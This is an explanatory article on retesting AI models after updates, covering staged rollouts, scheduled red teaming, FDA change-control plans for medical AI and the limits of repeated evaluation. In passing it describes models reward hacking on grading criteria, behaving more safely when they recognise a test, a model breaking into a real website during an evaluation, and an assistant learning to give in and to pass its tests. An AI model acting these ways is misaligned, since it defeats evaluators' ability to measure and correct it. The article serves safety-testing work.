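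Releasing an update to a small group first suits failures that are frequent and reversible, such as refusing to give someone a recipe. It also depends on monitoring for the right problem. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group first, but measured whether users liked it rather than whether it was sycophantic. False alarms also make real failures harder to find. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, then 100,000 conversations containing two real failures will also produce about ten false alarms.

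Gradual release offers almost no protection against rare catastrophes. Suppose an update gives usable help with a weapon once in a billion conversations. A 30-day trial at 1% of traffic covers three million conversations, so it has about a 0.3% chance of producing at least one such failure, which monitoring would probably miss. After full release, one would occur every 100 days on average, and rolling back the update wouldn't undo what a user had already learned.

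Capable attackers may also be absent from the trial. If 20 of them use the product, a trial on a random 1% of users has an 82% chance of including none of them. A red team is much better suited to this kind of risk because it searches for the dangerous conversation instead of waiting for it to occur.

### Testing on a fixed schedule

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests red teaming high-risk agents every three months and others twice a year, using both the original attacks and new ones each time. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it offers a product that schedules such tests, but the reasoning is sound. A fixed schedule can catch problems that tests triggered by updates could miss, such as a new attack technique, a supplier's unannounced update or the combined effect of many small edits. Outsiders can also check a deadline more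 easily than a promise to test "significant" changes.

But an update that weakens refusals just after a quarterly test could go unnoticed for three months. If updates come at random times, the average wait for the next test is about six weeks. Microsoft therefore tests after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool, as well as on a schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly recommends that companies base the frequency of testing on both elapsed time and growth in effective compute.

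### Advance plans for medical AI

The FDA can approve some changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. To seek this approval, the manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects.

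The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. It can release a change without another application if the change is in the plan and passes its tests. A change that is missing from the plan or fails its tests will probably need new authorization. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

A webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's update plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to work faster, provided accuracy stays above a set level. A version that works 20% faster with equivalent accuracy can go straight to users. A version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application, because the plan does not include that change.

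Retesting uses data kept apart from training. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on a locked test set, with no patients shared between training and testing. It also had to perform at least as well as the old version for subgroups of patients. Plans for testing updates are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024.

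A similar plan could speed up safety fixes for chatbots. A developer and a regulator might agree that a retrained classifier can go live once it catches 99% of a hidden set of attacks and keeps false positives within a fixed limit. The developer would still have to run the test but wouldn't have to wait for permission afterwards.

The comparison has limits. Fibresolve does one job, while people can ask a chatbot about almost anything. After the August discussion paper, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. The agency acknowledged that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Attackers also change their methods to fool a model, while lung scans don't change in response to the software. And a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, so it is little help against a new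 kind of jailbreak.

A company that builds a device on someone else's model also doesn't control that model's updates, so it can't plan for them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, perhaps through contracts or technical controls.

Finally, an advance plan assumes that a change stays roughly where the developer intended. Usama and Qadir achieved this on multiple-choice questions by also training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on unrelated prompts. Several kinds of update then passed a statistical test that limited changes outside the declared subject to 5%. None passed in open-ended chat, where processing requests in different batches alone changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses.

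A 5% limit would also be too loose for safety. If harmful requests make up less than 5% of traffic, a model could start complying with all of them and still pass. Testers would need a separate, much stricter limit for those requests.

### Limits of repeated testing

A test becomes less informative as developers use it to choose between versions. If 20 candidate models each fail 2% of the time, the lowest failure rate among them on the same 1,000 prompts will average about 1.2%, purely by luck. A developer that releases that model will think it has greatly improved safety, but a fresh test would show about 2% again.

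*RADE* therefore recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise calls for evaluating a new version independently of the scores used to select it. Training can make the problem worse. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites measurements of reward hacking in models trained on medical grading criteria, where a model earns a higher score without doing the job better. It cautions that this evidence comes mainly from preprints.

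A model might also recognize a test and behave more cautiously than it does with users. Suppose it normally gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests, but to only 0.1% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, its measured rate is 1.05%. If an update raises recognition to 80%, the measured rate falls to 0.48%, although users are no safer.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised this danger as a possibility in January 2026 but didn't measure it. The model that broke into a real website during Irregular's evaluation apparently mistook reality for a test. This suggests that such confusion can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show how often models recognize safety tests.

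Expert time is a more immediate limit. AISI's expert needed seven hours to find one universal jailbreak. At that rate, searching 18 models on five subjects would take 630 hours, or about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person, and a search that finds nothing could take longer. METR and Redwood Research each sent only one researcher to OpenAI for their 2026 review. Automated tests can cover more versions, leaving experts to investigate the largest changes and invent new attacks.

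Models that learn while in use would be the hardest to test repeatedly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to give in, even without anyone attacking it. It could also learn from the tests how to pass them.

One proposed remedy is to limit how far a model can drift from the version testers examined, and to retest it automatically when it reaches the limit. Usama and Qadir's guarantees can cover a series of updates, but the permitted changes add up. Four updates with a 5% limit each could change as many as 20% of decisions outside their declared subjects, and after 20 such updates no guarantee would remain.

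The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive an update. That might take less effort than testing behaviour, but Kadadekar's compressed models lost most of their refusals even though the internal direction associated with refusing stayed almost intact.

Frontier models don't yet learn this way at scale, but their stored memories, tool policies and workflows do change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* therefore recommends testing the whole configuration. A developer can't red-team every user's memory, but it could test the model with memories like those that build up over months, including a long record of a user's delusions.
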